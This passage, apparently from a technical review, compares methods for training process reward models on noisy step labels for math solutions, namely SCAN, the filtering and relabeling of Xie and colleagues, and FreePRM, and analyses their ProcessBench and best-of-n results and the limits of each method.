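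Softening the labels of only the two steps before the mark worked better than softening none or all of them. Without softening, the PRM quickly overfitted the wrong labels. Softening every label also hurt training, presumably because many correct early steps got labels below 1.

### SCAN's results and a replication

A PRM trained on 101,000 of these solutions has an average F1 of 56.8 on ProcessBench, and one trained on 197,000 has 59.1. The larger dataset adds solutions and labels from two more completers and took 374.5 GPU-hours in all. The SCAN paper's abstract reports the 59.1 as an improvement of 39.2 points, measured from the 19.9 that Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct scores when prompted to find errors, before any PRM training. The 39.2 points therefore include everything a model gains from becoming a PRM, and most of that has nothing to do with noise.

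A fairer comparison combined each kind of Monte Carlo label with step judgments from QwQ-32B. With 100,000 samples each, the PRM trained without SCAN's corrections scored 52.5 and the one trained with them scored 60.8. Best-of-8 accuracy rose from 69.0% to 70.3%. The corrections probably add about eight points to the first score in this setting, though each figure seems to come from one training run.

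The PRM with an F1 of 59.1 also beats the one trained on human labels, which scores 56.5, but its advantage depends on the kind of problem:

| Problem set | Errors found, SCAN | Errors found, PRM800K | Flawless passed, SCAN | Flawless passed, PRM800K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 72.9% | 53.1% | 90.7% | 95.3% |
| MATH | 58.6% | 48.0% | 73.6% | 90.1% |
| OlympiadBench | 44.2% | 35.7% | 47.8% | 87.3% |
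| Omni-MATH | 37.8% | 29.8% | 53.1% | 86.3% |

SCAN finds more errors than the PRM trained on human labels on all four sets, but it also rejects more flawless solutions. On OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH, it rejects about half of them and its F1 is no better than the other PRM's, so its whole lead in F1 comes from the two easier sets. SCAN keeps only problems that a small completer can usually solve, so its training data contain few long and difficult flawless solutions.

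On best-of-8, the larger dataset gives 70.1%, compared with 69.3% for human labels and 68.7% for a majority vote. When Llama-3.1-8B generated the answers, the larger dataset gave 57.2% and human labels gave 56.3%, but two public PRMs that Ding and colleagues compared did slightly better than both.

Jia and colleagues re-ran SCAN as a baseline for their own method, which learns from final answers with a pooled loss. They trained every PRM on the Math-Shepherd problems and found much smaller gains. The table also includes a ranking loss, which trains on the order of the step scores instead of their size. The best-of-n column averages results for three generators at 8, 32 and 64 candidates. Majority vote scores 50.2% on the same test.

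| Training method | F1, Qwen 7B | F1, Llama 3B | Best-of-n, Qwen 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Monte Carlo labels | 27.8 | 21.8 | 53.8% |
| SCAN | 29.1 | 25.9 | 54.2% |
| Ranking loss | 38.1 | 30.2 | 52.0% |
| Pooled loss on final answers | 40.2 | 37.6 | 55.2% |

SCAN gained 1.3 points with the 7-billion-parameter model and 4.1 with the smaller one. On Omni-MATH, the larger model did slightly worse with SCAN than without it.

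The re-run left out much of the original method. Jia and colleagues reused Math-Shepherd's solutions and marked errors, used MetaMath-Llemma-7B as the completer, and estimated each solve rate from 16 answers instead of 64 or 128. They softened the labels of the two steps before each mark, as the method requires, but don't mention dropping problems with a low solve rate. If they kept those problems, they tested softening without selection, and the small gain suggests that selection provides much of the method's benefit. This fits another result from Ding and colleagues, who found that SCAN's corrections cut the share of wrongly labeled ProcessBench solutions from 56.2% to 19.1% with one completer and from 51.8% to 29.4% with another. Softening doesn't move the marked error, so most of that reduction probably comes from selection.

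The comparison with the other two methods is less even because Jia and colleagues tuned the pooled loss's temperature and the ranking loss's cutoff on ProcessBench's MATH problems, but used the yes-or-no predictions of the two PRMs trained on Monte Carlo labels without tuning a cutoff. A tuned cutoff might have helped those PRMs too.

### Discarding lucky continuations and disputed labels

Xie and colleagues work on the labels both before training and between training rounds. Before training, they apply the filter that brought their labels closer to human ones. A 7-billion-parameter language model judges the continuations and discards those that succeeded by correcting the step being tested. In the cosine example, the filter discards the one successful continuation from the false identity, so none of the eight counts as a success and the step is labeled "incorrect".

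The filter does not address false alarms, and it can miss silent repairs, where a continuation abandons the bad result with no acknowledgment. Under its instructions, the judge decides whether the step is correct, answering "Incorrect" when the continuation fixed a flaw in the step and "Correct" when the step is sound and needed no fixing. A flawed step that is never fixed fits neither description.

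Once a PRM has trained on the filtered labels, it scores every step in its own training data. Where the score differs from the label by more than a threshold δ, the score replaces the label:

$$\tilde{y}_t^{\text{new}}=\begin{cases} r_t & \text{if } |r_t-\tilde{y}_t|>\delta\\ \tilde{y}_t & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

A new PRM then trains on the revised labels. Xie and colleagues do this three times, with thresholds of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. If the false identity is labeled 1 and the PRM scores it 0.05, its new label is 0.05, so the new PRM is no longer trained to score it as correct. A correct step labeled 1 is also relabeled 0.05 if the PRM hasn't yet learned to recognize it and scores it 0.05.

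Xie and colleagues justify the replacement by arguing that few labels are wrong after filtering, so when the model strongly disagrees with a label, the label is more likely to be wrong than the prediction. Their own measurements don't support this argument well, because about 31% of the filtered labels from the completer and judge that produced the training data still differed from the human labels.

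The gains are large all the same. All three PRMs below started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B and trained on the same 128,000 solutions.

| Training labels | Average F1 on ProcessBench | Best-of-8 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Plain Monte Carlo | 30.4 | 71.5% |
| After the filter | 44.3 | 74.7% |
| After the filter and relabeling | 57.4 | 75.9% |

The best-of-8 figures are for answers by a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. Its single greedy answer, written by always taking the most likely next word, is right 72.7% of the time, and a majority vote over eight samples is right 75.8% of the time. So the PRM trained on plain Monte Carlo labels picked worse answers than the generator gives without any reranking, and the full method ended up a tenth of a point ahead of the vote. Counting votes needs no PRM. The picture varies with the generator:

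| Generator | Greedy answer | Majority vote | Plain Monte Carlo | Filter | Filter and relabeling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | 59.8% | 66.3% | 60.4% | 63.2% | 65.4% |
| 7B | 68.8% | 72.1% | 70.1% | 71.2% | 73.0% |
| 14B | 72.7% | 75.8% | 71.5% | 74.7% | 75.9% |
| 32B | 77.9% | 75.1% | 69.7% | 75.1% | 76.5% |

Cleaner labels improved reranking with every generator, by a total of 2.9 to 6.8 points. But reranking with the final PRM did worse than majority voting on the smallest generator's answers, and worse than the largest generator's single greedy answer.

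Nearly all of the improvement on ProcessBench comes from finding more errors. On OlympiadBench, the full method raised the share of errors the PRM located from 12.6% to 35.8%, but the share of flawless solutions it passed barely changed, from 60.1% to 60.5%. The filter should have this effect, because it targets missed errors. Xie and colleagues say the relabeling deals with the remaining false alarms. However, relabeling raised the pass rate on Omni-MATH from 55.7% to 61.9% but barely changed it on the other three sets, while the share of errors found rose by 10 to 13 points on all four.

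In two example solutions, the filtered and final PRMs scored a wrong step lower and a correct step higher than the plain Monte Carlo PRM did. The wrong step stated that 481 is prime, though it is 13 × 37. It scored 0.89 with the plain PRM, 0.43 with the filtered one and 0.36 with the final one. The correct step converted a base-3 number to 23, and it scored 0.40 with the plain PRM and about 0.9 with the other two. The higher score for the correct step is a little surprising, since the filter can't fix labels that mark correct steps as wrong. Perhaps cleaner labels on other steps helped the PRM score this one correctly.

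How much each stage contributed is less certain than the total gain. The accuracies that Xie and colleagues report for the filtered PRM imply an average F1 of about 47, not 44.3. Each relabeling round also adds a pass over the training data, and they report no PRM trained for the same number of passes on unrevised labels, so extra training could account for some of the last 13 points. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the same sequence gave 26.0, 32.4 and 39.0, a smaller gain in the same direction.

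### A third answer for unsure steps

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *FreePRM*, change the model's output as well as its loss. They label every step of a solution by its final answer, so all five steps of the cosine solution count as incorrect, including the two that are right. The PRM then divides its probability among three answers, correct (c), wrong (w) and unsure (u), which add up to 1. For a step labeled incorrect, training pushes w + u toward 1 some of the time and w alone toward 1 the rest of the time. A random draw decides which, and includes u with probability u. The average loss is

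$$-\left[\,u\log(w+u)+(1-u)\log w\,\right]$$

A PRM that is unsure about a step can therefore satisfy much of the loss without classifying the step as wrong. For example, suppose that w = 0.05, u = 0.5 and c = 0.45 for the first step of the cosine solution, which states that cosine repeats every 360°. Cross-entropy would push w upward with a slope of 1/0.05 = 20, while the slope under this loss is 0.5/0.55 + 0.5/0.05, or about 10.9. Sun and colleagues prove that the slope is always smaller than under cross-entropy by at least u².

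This reduces the effect of wrong labels but gives no guarantee like the one for symmetric losses. The slope still grows without limit as w approaches 0, unless u is 1. The slope also shrinks for correct labels as well as wrong ones.

The model could also cheat by answering "unsure" to everything. Sun and colleagues say that the random draw prevents this by making the all-unsure answer unstable. The argument doesn't seem to hold as written, because at u = 1 the average loss is 0, the lowest possible value, for either label. The draw did help in their experiments, possibly because each training update depends on one draw, not the average over draws.

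Treating the last step differently is a stronger safeguard. The last step gets no unsure option, and its loss has three times the weight of other steps' losses. This step usually states the final answer, so a label that comes from the final answer is most reliable there.

Sun and colleagues trained on Math-Shepherd's problems and solutions without its step labels. The average F1 was 53.0, compared with 28.9 for the PRM trained on Math-Shepherd's Monte Carlo labels with ordinary cross-entropy. They tested the parts of the method on 20% of the data:

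| Version | Average F1 |
|---|---|
| No random draw, no special last step | 28.5 |
| Random draw only | 34.3 |
| Random draw, last step weighted 3 times | 49.1 |
| Random draw, last step weighted 5 times | 35.9 |
| Random draw, last step weighted 7 times | 31.4 |

Most of the gain came from the last step and depended heavily on the exact weight. The results also varied erratically with the amount of training data. Training on 20% of the data gave 49.1, 40% gave 41.7, 80% gave 46.4 and all of it gave 53.0. Differences of several points between runs are therefore not reliable, and the peak at a weight of 3 may be partly luck.

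Part of the gap to 28.9 may again come from the cutoff, since FreePRM did best when it flagged every step whose probability of being correct was below 0.9, rather than the usual 0.5. On best-of-n, which uses no cutoff, FreePRM only matched PRMs trained with automatic step labels. With eight samples, though, it beat majority voting by more than ten points for two of the four generators.

### Which mistakes each remedy can repair

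The remedies that use only the noisy labels share a limit that shows in their scores. Suppose labelers accept every correct step, so correct steps score 1, but miss some share of the errors of one type. The table gives the score that a plainly wrong step of that type would get with unlimited data. The relabeling row applies the three thresholds of Xie and colleagues in turn.

| Remedy | 20% missed | 40% missed | 60% missed | 80% missed | All missed |
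|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 1 |
| Generalized cross-entropy, q = 0.5 | 0.06 | 0.31 | 0.69 | 0.94 | 1 |
| Absolute error | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Three rounds of relabeling | 0.01 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.99 | 1 |
| Loss correction, true rate for the type | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | No answer |

At a cutoff of 0.5, the first four rows give the same verdicts. Robust losses and relabeling push scores further toward the majority label. This helps when labelers usually catch an error, because a score of 0.01 leaves more room for estimation error than a score of 0.20. It does harm when they usually miss the error. If they miss it 80% of the time, cross-entropy gives the mistake a score of 0.80, and a developer could still catch it by raising the cutoff to 0.9. Relabeling raises the score to 0.99, and absolute error gives the mistake the same score as a correct step.

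Relabeling removes labels that conflict with the PRM's predictions, so it misses wrong labels that the PRM has learned to predict. If every step with a certain type of error is labeled "correct", the PRM learns to predict "correct" for those steps, and relabeling never revises those labels. An exception may be a PRM trained from a language model that can already detect the error, because relabeling early in training could preserve that ability. This may explain some of the gains that Xie and colleagues found, but they didn't test it.

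Monte Carlo labels can miss mistakes in solutions that still reach the right answer, as Ding and colleagues acknowledge. SCAN puts such solutions into the training data as flawless without examining their steps, and FreePRM labels all of their steps correct. A better loss can't supply the missing information about those steps. Wrong reference answers cause a similar problem. When Ding and colleagues added synthetic mathematics problems to their data, performance fell, and they suspect that many of those problems were unsolvable or had wrong reference answers.

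The errors that SCAN still misses may reflect these limits. In a hand check of 60 ProcessBench samples, the PRM handled 15 of 20 calculation errors correctly, but only 9 of 20 logical errors and 10 of 20 concept or formula errors. A multiplication error usually makes the final answer wrong, but an unjustified step may not. With 20 samples per group, the difference is suggestive at best, and logical errors may simply be harder to recognize.

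Information from outside the noisy labels can fill such a gap. The simplest source is a small set of clean labels, as in *CleanRM*, but the set has to include the type of error being corrected. If 27% of steps are wrong and one type makes up a fifth of the errors, 1,000 randomly chosen steps contain about 54 examples of it. If the type makes up 1% of the errors, they contain about three, which is too few to estimate a noise rate. Checking steps that a second labeler disputes would find rare types faster than checking steps at random.

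Having a language model read the steps is another, cheaper way to check the labels. Xie and colleagues' filter and Zhang and colleagues' consensus filtering both do this. With the smaller dataset, supervision from QwQ-32B raised SCAN's F1 above what its Monte Carlo labels achieved alone. Chen, Wang and colleagues, in *From Mathematical Reasoning to Code*, go further and keep only steps for which several language models agree on the location of the error. Even then, a mistake that all the models accept stays in the data.
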